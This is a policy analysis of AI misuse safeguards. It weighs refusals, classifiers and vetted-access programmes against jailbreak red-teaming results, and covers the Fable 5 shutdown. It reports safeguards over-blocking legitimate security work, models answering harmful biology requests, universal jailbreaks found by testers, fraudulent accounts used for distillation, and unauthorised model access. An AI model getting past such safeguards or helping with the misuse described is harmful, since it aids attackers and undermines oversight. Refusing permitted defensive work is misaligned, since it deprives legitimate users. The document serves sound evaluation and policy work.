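Refusals can also get worse from one version to the next. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, got early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026. One of its benchmarks asks a model to help evade the screening of DNA orders. With the biology classifiers off, the first version it tested refused 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI learned of the problem on October 30 and supplied an updated version that refused every request. The public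 release followed on November 17.

The versions with full production safeguards blocked every request throughout, because the classifiers blocked what the model no longer refused. Defence in depth worked as intended here, but testing only the complete product would have produced a perfect score and would not have shown that the model's own refusals had almost stopped working. SecureBio says those refusals matter because a jailbreak may get past the classifiers and because developers may switch the classifiers off for vetted users.

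Anthropic reported a milder decline in Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5. The model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, although it rarely refused harmless questions on sensitive subjects. A regulator that accepted one version's refusals as a safeguard would therefore need new test results for the next version.

### Anthropic's classifier study

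*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports unusually detailed results for filters. The researchers, all at Anthropic, compared four classifier systems designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants in a bounty programme tried to find one jailbreak that would produce detailed answers to eight forbidden questions.

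For each question, an AI grader listed the points a full answer should contain and counted how many each response covered. The grading instructions in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, also cover whether an answer offers concrete steps. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. A jailbreak that produced harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions was classed as a "high-risk vulnerability".

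| Classifier system | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Bounty jailbreaks that answered all eight questions | Ordinary user requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Redesigned version | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.050% |

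Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, which protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, but no jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Testers found high-risk vulnerabilities at a lower rate in the production version than in the two versions before it, but this difference is uncertain because the production version's rate is based on a single vulnerability.

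Cunningham and colleagues' headline finding of no universal jailbreak also uses a strict test, which requires a jailbreak to work on all eight target questions. Early in the paper, they define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions in a field. The jailbreak they found arguably meets that definition, since it worked on at least six of the eight. Someone planning an attack might need only a few of the answers, or might find that the half-detailed ones lacked the details they needed.

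The two-stage version gives a stronger reason for caution. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on it without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would get it to answer every question. But a footnote reports that expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The testers' skill evidently mattered more than the number of attempts. The paper reports no such success against the production version.

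Getting past a filter can also leave the attacker with a less useful model. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 and tested it on graduate-level science questions, on which random guessing scores about 25%. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one jailbreak and to 32.3% with the other. Because the loss varied so much, the researchers think attackers can probably find jailbreaks that do less damage to the model's abilities.

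The study also measured whether different layers miss the same requests, which the case for defence in depth depends on. It compared a probe, which uses the main model's internal activity, with classifiers that are separate models. The probe's scores on jailbreak attempts correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Pairing the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers. These results support combining different kinds of detector, although both kinds still assess only content.

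### What expert testers have found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has attacked more of these systems than most outside testers. Its researcher Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that every system the institute had tested was vulnerable, but that the effort required varied greatly. Getting past the safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time required rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. This increase of about 42-fold is close to the 40-fold difference in expert effort that AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives for two models released six months apart.

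Davies found that differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). He attributed improvements in resistance to engineering effort. If so, regulators can't assume that safeguards will improve just because models become more capable, but a legal duty that makes developers invest more in safeguards could improve them.

In February 2026 the institute developed a stronger attack method. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the US think tank CNAS, the method made jailbreaks easier to find again. Anthropic's classifier study came out a month earlier, so its results may overstate how well the same system would resist attack now.

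In April, the institute developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The technology news site The Decoder reports that it worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

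Work that takes experts six hours may take a criminal much longer. When the institute tested OpenAI's biology safeguards earlier, OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal policies and the reasoning of the safety monitors. The company also switched off individual layers so that the testers could examine the others. Outsiders get none of this help, but they have no deadline, and many people can use a jailbreak once one person has found it.

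OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, roughly 80 years on one A100, a chip widely used for AI, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Even so, according to second-hand accounts of the model's system card, the institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI's policy is to reproduce each reported jailbreak, fix it and test again. If the accounts are right, each set of fixes still left a universal jailbreak that experts could find in the next round.

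GPT-6 Astra did better. OpenAI's automated attackers, which could see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the complete system. OpenAI told them which layer had blocked each attempt, which made weak points easier to find. None of them found a jailbreak, which counted only if it produced help that OpenAI's policies forbid and left the model able to do the task well.

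This result is encouraging but less independent than a government test, because OpenAI chose the organisations, had worked with them on earlier models and defined success. Its account does not include the number of hours they spent, so readers cannot compare their effort with the six hours spent on GPT-5.5.

These results support the *International AI Safety Report*'s view that developers may need to layer their safeguards. They also show that experts can sometimes defeat all the layers at once, as they did with GPT-5.5.

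### Why Anthropic could say Fable 5 had no known universal jailbreak

On June 30, 2026, Anthropic wrote that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. But according to CNAS, the company's documentation for the model had already reported a jailbreak by the AI Security Institute. The institute's testers got it to work in a single exchange within hours and extended it to long agentic tasks within days.

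Both statements can be true because they describe different properties of a jailbreak. "Universal" refers to how many kinds of forbidden request it unlocks. The institute's progress from one exchange to agentic work refers to how long and complicated a task can be before the jailbreak stops working. A jailbreak could work for days on one kind of forbidden task and fail on every other kind. CNAS recommends that governments rate the two properties separately.

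Anthropic also considers what a jailbreak produces. It calls a jailbreak "minor" if it unlocks only requests that the classifiers block as a precaution, such as finding a software flaw that weaker models can also find. It classified all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor, including the Amazon finding that had led to the government's order. If the company's assessment of its own product is right, testers got past the filters but did not reach the dangerous abilities that the filters were meant to block.

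SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 soon after launch, and that Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak. With no agreed definition of a jailbreak, outsiders have little basis for deciding who was right.

For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This differs from reporting no universal jailbreak, because ratings on the company's draft severity scale also depend on how easily others could discover and use a technique. A universal jailbreak that was very hard to find might therefore rate below critical. A regulator comparing the two versions would have to notice the change in wording.

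### What the safety margin costs

A filter with a wider safety margin misses fewer dangerous requests, but it blocks many more harmless ones for each extra dangerous one it stops, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are dangerous. At a loose setting, a filter stops 90 of them and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest, about 500 requests. At a strict setting, it stops 99 but wrongly blocks 2%, about 20,000 requests. The strict setting stops nine more dangerous requests and blocks about 19,500 more harmless ones, or more than 2,000 for each extra dangerous request stopped. That trade could be a good one if the nine requests concern pandemic viruses and a poor one if they concern software flaws that any security scanner can find.

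SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's models show a similar trade-off. It gave the models a set of biology requests that it thought they should refuse and a set of harmless questions. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the first set, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about half as many requests got through. But Astra also blocked 4.7% of the harmless questions, compared with 1% for Sol. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a stricter setting.

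Astra answered about one in six of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, although the four red-teaming organisations had found no qualifying jailbreak. The organisations looked for breaches of OpenAI's policies, while SecureBio used its own list of what a model should refuse. SecureBio also notes that the answers it counts as failures vary substantially in risk. A regulator would have to decide which standard to use before it could say whether Astra had passed.

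Better training and better filters can improve the trade-off between blocking harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. In OpenAI's own tests of refusals in biology, the failure rate on the most severe requests fell from 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% for Astra, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. Anthropic's classifiers also improved. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for the first system in 2025, but their own version of that older design refused only 0.073% of ordinary requests, so the like-for-like improvement was much smaller.

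Safeguards can disrupt use much more often when a developer deliberately chooses a wide safety margin. Fable 5's safeguards intervened in up to 5% of sessions in early data, whereas the filter built for Sonnet 4.5 flagged one request in 2,000. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and Fable's filters cover cybersecurity as well as weapons. After the Amazon finding, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but the company acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

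Refusals affect some users much more than averages like these suggest. OpenAI tested whether Astra's safeguards would let defenders produce proof-of-concept exploits, which show whether a flaw is dangerous and how urgently to fix it. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with the standard safeguards and 92% with the settings for vetted members of Daybreak Blue. A security tester without that access would therefore find the model almost useless for this job, even if the average user never noticed a refusal. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might interrupt work that doesn't appear directly related to cybersecurity, such as long-running agent tasks.

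### When users can remove the safeguards

Downloaded open-weight models have only their trained refusals as safeguards, and according to Davies, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Even that comparison may overstate how well refusals hold up, since users can remove them instead of looking for a jailbreak.

OpenAI gave SecureBio a version of GPT-6.2 Astra, never released publicly, that had no biological safeguards in either the model or the surrounding system. That version refused none of the requests in the DNA-screening benchmark and scored 69.8% on it. The safeguards had blocked users' access to this ability without removing it from the model. Someone who has downloaded a model can try to produce a version without safeguards, and the developer can't stop them with a later update.

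### Misuse outside the laboratory

Refusals have also failed against real attackers. In late 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the operation through monitoring, investigated it and banned the accounts, but by its account a small number of the intrusions had already succeeded.

Nobody can turn cases like this into a success rate, because the public learns only of attacks that someone detected and chose to disclose. Suppose a developer finds ten accounts in a year that used jailbreaks for serious crime. If its monitoring catches half of such accounts, it missed another ten, and if it catches one in 20, it missed another 190. The developer can't easily tell which is true, because a good jailbreak makes a dangerous request look harmless to the monitoring system. Developers of open-weight models usually have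 no records to search.

Red-team results are estimates of how much work it takes to find a jailbreak, not of how many people will do that work or what they will achieve with the result. A seven-hour search is a real obstacle to someone acting on impulse but a minor one for an intelligence service. If the finder shares the jailbreak, the search only has to happen once. Divided among 100 criminals, seven hours is about four minutes each. How much protection those hours provide depends heavily on how quickly the developer notices and blocks the jailbreak.

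## How well access restrictions hold up

Outsiders know less about how access restrictions fail than about how filters fail. Testers have spent thousands of hours attacking filters and published many of the results. Most of the evidence on restrictions comes from a leak to journalists, developers' accusations against other companies, and a market in resold accounts.

### How Anthropic vets users

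In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, a closed programme that gave organisations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. The trade site Red Hot Cyber says the programme was limited to about 200 organisations, including US government agencies, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft.

Other security professionals apply through a separate scheme, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes. Since October it has had three tiers.

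| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

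An individual must show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs evidence such as an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A company's own red team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This confirmation gives some assurance that tests are authorised, which an identity check does not, but it is a promise about future tests, and Anthropic doesn't check each one.

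Other conditions also depend on the applicant's word. Organisations in the upper tiers "attest" that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. Anthropic's software enforces some of the remaining conditions. On its developer platform, for example, an organisation that exceeds its limit of approved users loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. An auditor could confirm compliance with the user limit from Anthropic's systems, but would need the customer's personnel files to confirm the background checks.

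Members must let Anthropic retain their data, except for organisations that already had an exemption. Anthropic has no stored conversations from those organisations to search if it later becomes suspicious, so it relies more on the original vetting.

Anthropic decides who gets access, and it can narrow or withdraw that access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access, the top tier, but the published terms don't give any outside body a role in setting the criteria. Anthropic says Glasswing members move into this tier without new approval for current models, so some of the most powerful access goes to organisations it vetted under the older arrangement.

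### OpenAI's equivalent

OpenAI's scheme is called both Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak. Companies must identify themselves and describe their professional use. Individuals must pass a government ID check, and since September 1, 2026 they have also had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members who don't comply return to standard access.

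OpenAI limits the scheme to approved internal use, so members can't pass their access on to their own customers. When GPT-5.5 was current, its specialised security version could require further approval. OpenAI's contract also removes the usual limits on a customer's liability, which gives companies a financial reason to guard their logins.

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that these measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work in combination with the company's other safeguards. Anthropic also keeps some safeguards on in every access tier and warns that they may sometimes block work the tier allows.

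### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

The best-known failure involved Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published about two weeks after Anthropic announced the model, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them was a contractor.

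Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person who supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic did not confirm the group's account, but said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems and had no indication that the activity went further.

The group reportedly did not use the model for hacking. If so, the incident did little harm only because of how the group chose to use the model. The careful selection of Glasswing members did not keep the group out, because it came in through a supplier. A larger programme has more logins that can leak. If each of 200 organisations had an independent 1% chance of leaking a login in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

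The incident also weakens the argument that a failed access check leaves a useful record. If the intruders used an approved account, an auditor searching the logs for unapproved ones would have missed them. To find them, the auditor would have had to judge whether the account's activity was unusual, which is similar to the judgements involved in filtering.

Criminals also steal the keys that let software use an AI service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who took a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The Cyber Verification Program requires members to replace any such keys at least every seven days, which would have limited the attacker to a week. From December 15, 2026, the program will no longer allow long-lived keys even in the lowest tier.

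### False and resold accounts

Public models have much weaker checks on who is using them. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, but many people there use it anyway. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. It also said that one reseller network had controlled more than 20,000 false accounts at once.

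Anthropic then made a larger allegation against Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Anthropic told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5, 2026. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which an ordinary programmer could reach, so most of the accounts may not have looked suspicious individually. In September, Anthropic put the total for May to July at more than 151 million exchanges. It said that when it banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved the traffic to another group.

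Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. The Chinese newspaper Global Times quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime. He attributed the allegations to anxiety about losing technological dominance and noted that distillation is a common technique (Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). His reply challenges Anthropic's motives more than its numbers. In September, three US agencies said Alibaba and five other Chinese companies had systematically extracted capabilities from American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The advisory supports Anthropic's account, although the US government is not a neutral party.

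Ordinary customers get around the country ban too. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) draws on a study by Zilan Qian for ChinaTalk to describe a market that gets buyers past location blocks, phone checks and even live identity checks. The buyers include students, professors and hobbyists, and some pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. The low price isn't a reliable measure of how weak the checks are, because some sellers share one subscription among several people or secretly supply a cheaper model. But the checks clearly haven't made access scarce. A committee report quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, found that top listings for Claude on the shopping site Taobao showed 50,000 transactions.

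Anthropic alleges that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days without telling the customers which model was answering. If so, Anthropic could have checked the account holder's identity and still learned nothing about the people who wrote the requests.

These cases tested a country ban on products with open sign-up, so they are weaker evidence about programmes that require references and accreditation. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which was open to the general public. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that restricting access works, since the companies could get much of what they wanted from Claude Opus with less trouble. Programmes that offer extra access attract impostors if their checks are light, and in February Anthropic listed security research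 programmes among the routes people most often exploited to set up false accounts.

In biology, Anthropic's filters seem to have worked better than its access controls. Its September report described researchers linked to "state actors of concern who routinely evade our access controls", but judged that its filters robustly protected the subjects they were built to restrict. Most of the research it found was ordinary civilian science. Anthropic was assessing its own filters, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the weakness of its access controls. It concluded that it needed filters for the most dangerous content, trusted access for legitimate users, and enough stored data to notice misuse.

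Export controls on AI chips have a similar gap. Limiting where companies may ship chips doesn't by itself stop a foreign developer from using them remotely through a data centre in a third country. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. A company with false accounts and remote access to chips could therefore get around two restrictions that governments and developers expect to reinforce each other.

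### Comparing the two failure rates

As an invented example, suppose 100 malicious users want the same dangerous help. If a public model's safeguards fail against 5% of them, 5 succeed. If the developer instead offers an unfiltered model only to vetted users, and vetting wrongly admits 2 of the 100, 2 succeed. If those 2 also face the safeguards, the expected number of successes is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1.

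The order changes with the two failure rates:

| Malicious users admitted by vetting | Failure rate of safeguards | Successes: public model with safeguards | Successes: vetted users, no filters | Successes: vetted users with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100 | 5% | 5 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 2 of 100 | 1% | 1 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 10 of 100 | 5% | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 10 of 100 | 20% | 20 | 10 | 2 |

Vetting alone does better than safeguards alone only when it admits a smaller share of malicious users than the safeguards let through. Using both is best in every row, but the last column assumes that people who fool the vetting are no better than anyone else at defeating the safeguards. If the 2 malicious users who pass vetting in the first row can beat the safeguards half the time, the expected number who get past both is 1, ten times the table's figure.

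Vetting alone can also do worse than the public model because the unfiltered model is more capable. In the Anthropic study of classifiers, jailbroken models lost some of their ability to answer science questions, whereas a vetted user gets the unfiltered model's full ability. Suppose each success with the unfiltered model does three times as much harm as one with the jailbroken public model. In the first row, vetting alone then scores 2 × 3 = 6, against 5 for the public model. The two scores are equal when an unfiltered success is 2.5 times as harmful.

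Developers usually offer both versions, so applicants who fail vetting can still attack the public model. In the first row, the 98 rejected users would have 98 × 0.05 = 4.9 successes against the public model. The 2 users who got the unfiltered model bring the total to 6.9, which is worse than having no trusted access programme.

The programme can still reduce misuse if it lets the developer tighten the public version, blocking more doubtful requests because authorised testers have another way to do their work. If the public model's failure rate fell to 1% as a result, the total would be 0.98 + 2, or about 3. Anthropic took roughly this approach when it divided Fable 5 from Mythos 5. A regulator therefore needs to assess both versions together, since the restricted one may be the larger source of risk.

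An approved user can share a login, just as someone who finds a jailbreak can share it, so both kinds of failure can spread. Limits of 25 or 75 approved users don't control how many people use each login.

Nobody outside the companies can fill in this table with real figures. Developers publish failure rates for their filters, but Anthropic and OpenAI do not state on their programme pages how often vetting admits the wrong people. Assuming a rate of 2 in 100 is therefore no better supported than assuming 10 in 100.

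### What restrictions cost

The tiers exclude some skilled defenders. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, so a freelance penetration tester can't get the tier that allows exploit writing. The tester could apply as a firm, but a firm with no accreditation and no recent public credit for finding a flaw must have at least two certified testers and have been registered for at least a year. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because those organisations might pass the capability on.

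A security firm that wants to use Mythos for its clients must first qualify for its own internal work and then get separate approval for each service. Access through an outside cloud provider begins about five business days after approval. These delays matter most during a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, when responders can't wait days for access.

Identity checks also reduce applicants' privacy. Persona, an identity-checking company, holds their documents and selfies on Anthropic's behalf. Anthropic says it can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't copy them. Anthropic's privacy policy that took effect in July 2026 also covers templates of facial geometry, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. If these templates are stolen, people can't change their faces the way they would change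 a password.

Data retention creates a separate problem for security work, which often involves clients' code, stolen passwords and records of an attack. A firm may have promised a client not to share this material. OpenAI is trying to reduce this conflict with software that looks for suspicious patterns across a customer's requests without showing staff the content. CDO Magazine reports that OpenAI's earlier checks for customers with no data retention judged each exchange separately. The new system could catch misuse spread over many requests, but staff would find it harder to check whether an alarm was justified.

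Access restrictions can also exclude whole countries. The ban on commercial access in China extends to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. When Anthropic reviews applicants to the Cyber Verification Program, it considers their legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel them to hand over access. It can reject a defender on that ground even if the defender has done nothing wrong. US officials help review every applicant for the top tier, so a power company in another country needs the US government's cooperation to use that tier on its own grid. In June 2026, Glasswing partners lost all access to Mythos 5 when Anthropic suspended it in response to a US order.

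Developers can reduce some of these drawbacks without giving more people direct access. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, so some volunteers may get their code repaired without applying for anything. That helps with maintenance, but it doesn't help a defender who has to respond to an attack right away.

### How long the advantage lasts

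A restriction loses much of its value against skilled attackers once an open-weight model offers the same capability. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones, so restricting a new capability probably delays these attackers by months rather than years. This overall gap is only a rough guide to the gap in a particular dangerous capability. An open-weight model might catch up in everyday coding but remain much worse at finding unknown flaws, which is the skill that matters for a restriction on exploit writing.

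Anthropic said its Glasswing programme gave defenders time to repair software before comparable models became generally available or reached malicious actors. By October, about six months after the programme began, individual researchers could apply to use a Mythos-class model for defensive work and might get an answer in two days.

Slow vetting shortens the head start that access restrictions give defenders. If open-weight models catch up in six months, a defender who waits two weeks for approval loses about 8% of that head start, and one who waits three months loses half. Attackers lose nothing from the delay. A regulator who requires restrictions therefore has a reason to set a deadline for decisions on access applications.

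Restrictions may also lengthen the gap by making models harder to copy, because competitors can't train on the answers of a model they can't access. Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. It also alleges that Alibaba used answers from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to train three versions of Qwen.

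Filters on dangerous subjects offer little protection against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. The new model doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. A public model that refuses every dangerous request could therefore still help a competitor build a model without those refusals. Anthropic has a commercial interest in discouraging copying, so regulators should want independent researchers to repeat this work. If the finding holds up, it is a reason to restrict access even to models with excellent refusals and filters.

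A restriction on a fixed capability becomes pointless once open-weight models catch up, but restrictions can continue indefinitely if each new model is restricted in turn. Defenders who never qualify for access would then always be several months behind those who do.

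## Two cases in which authorities challenged safeguards

In the first half of 2026, authorities responded to safeguard failures in two public AI products. The failure in Anthropic's Fable 5 was narrow, and experts disputed whether it mattered. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced huge numbers of sexualised images of real people when users asked for them. A US government order cut off all users' access to Fable 5 within three days of its release, while most authorities dealing with Grok opened investigations and left it available.

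### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and that officials had not objected. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening about a report that its researchers had got past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, which makes it an unlikely accuser, and its reasons for testing the model remained unclear.

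Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said that the government then phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but did not describe the threat. The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

The directive barred only foreign nationals from access, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, because US export law treats giving controlled technology to a non-citizen as an export wherever that person is. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. In a client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed controls on users' nationality.

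Even a perfect nationality check would have been a poor safeguard against misuse, because it would have excluded a British hospital's security staff while admitting an American criminal. The order makes more sense as an attempt to keep a strategic technology from rival states, or to force Anthropic to withdraw the model, than to separate safe users from dangerous ones.

### What the government and Anthropic said

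David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public account from the government's side. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Dario Amodei refused when the administration asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that there would have been no order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

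On this account, officials objected to Anthropic's response at least as much as to the size of the failure. Regulators can reasonably care about the response, because a developer that dismisses one report may dismiss the next. But the episode therefore does not show how serious a jailbreak has to be before the US government considers a safeguard inadequate.

The model's abilities also mattered. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not considered national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. A jailbreak that officials would have ignored in a weaker model could therefore be grounds for action here.

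Anthropic replied in its June 12 statement that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor, previously known flaws, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It also compared the jailbreak's results with what weaker models could do.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic had good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers almost nothing new. Officials could accept that and still worry about what else the same technique might get a model with Mythos-level abilities to do. A handful of examples could not settle that question. Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. If the group had, officials had a much stronger reason to hurry, but it was unclear what evidence they had.

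### What outside experts thought

Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security and a former government cybersecurity adviser, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. According to Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, Moussouris agreed that the jailbreak was easy but thought it unlocked ordinary defensive work. Defenders need a model that can repair faulty code, explain why the repair matters and write tests to confirm it works. Moussouris called this "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security" and wrote that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the problem without making the model worse for defenders.

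Anthropic chose the reviewer, so the assessment was not fully independent. Kahn repeats an Axios report that an official said the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", and that hiring her might have helped bring on the order. A government body with its own testers would have been harder for either side to dismiss.

But about 100 security professionals, including people from Nvidia, Google and Adobe, sided with Moussouris and signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook. They asked the government to lift the controls and argued that models like Mythos were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Moussouris wrote in a post about the letter that the signatories were staking their reputations on the view that nothing in Amazon's paper justified the harm to defenders.

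The letter is persuasive about Amazon's findings but less so about the model. Anthropic itself wrote on June 30 that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model, and Kahn notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the AI Security Institute's simulated hacking courses. Officials had some reason to treat a flaw in that model's safeguards differently from a flaw in a weaker model's.

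Others doubted the government's motives. CyberScoop quotes Senator Mark Warner as saying that the administration had often been willing to weaken export controls and had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic". Earlier in the year, the Department of Defense had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. This does not prove that the order was political, but it shows why a power to withdraw models needs published criteria. Without them, nobody could tell whether an order was based on a technical judgement or on hostility toward the company.

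### What brought the models back

Access returned in stages, starting with vetted users. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer filters, to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1.

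In between, Anthropic had trained the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model might give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The government first restricted access, then accepted a better filter without requiring Anthropic to check the public's identities or limit Fable 5 to approved organisations. This is probably the clearest example so far of a government accepting behavioural safeguards for a public version of a model with very dangerous abilities.

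It is a weak precedent, however, because the new classifier's success rate measured only how well it stopped one known technique. The better evidence came from CAISI, the government's testing body, which tested the safeguards as a whole. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If the old ones were that strong, it is hard to see why they were inadequate on June 12.

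The settlement also included promises about Anthropic's conduct. The company undertook to:

- give government partners early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during testing
- investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, tell the government about them and share the new safeguards for independent testing
- supply computing power and dedicated teams for joint research
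- work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic presented these as commitments, some of them continuing earlier work, rather than as licence terms. They directly address the complaint that the company had not taken the report seriously. Commercial pressure probably helped too, since Bove notes that Anthropic had recently filed for a stock market listing and faced the threat of another shutdown.

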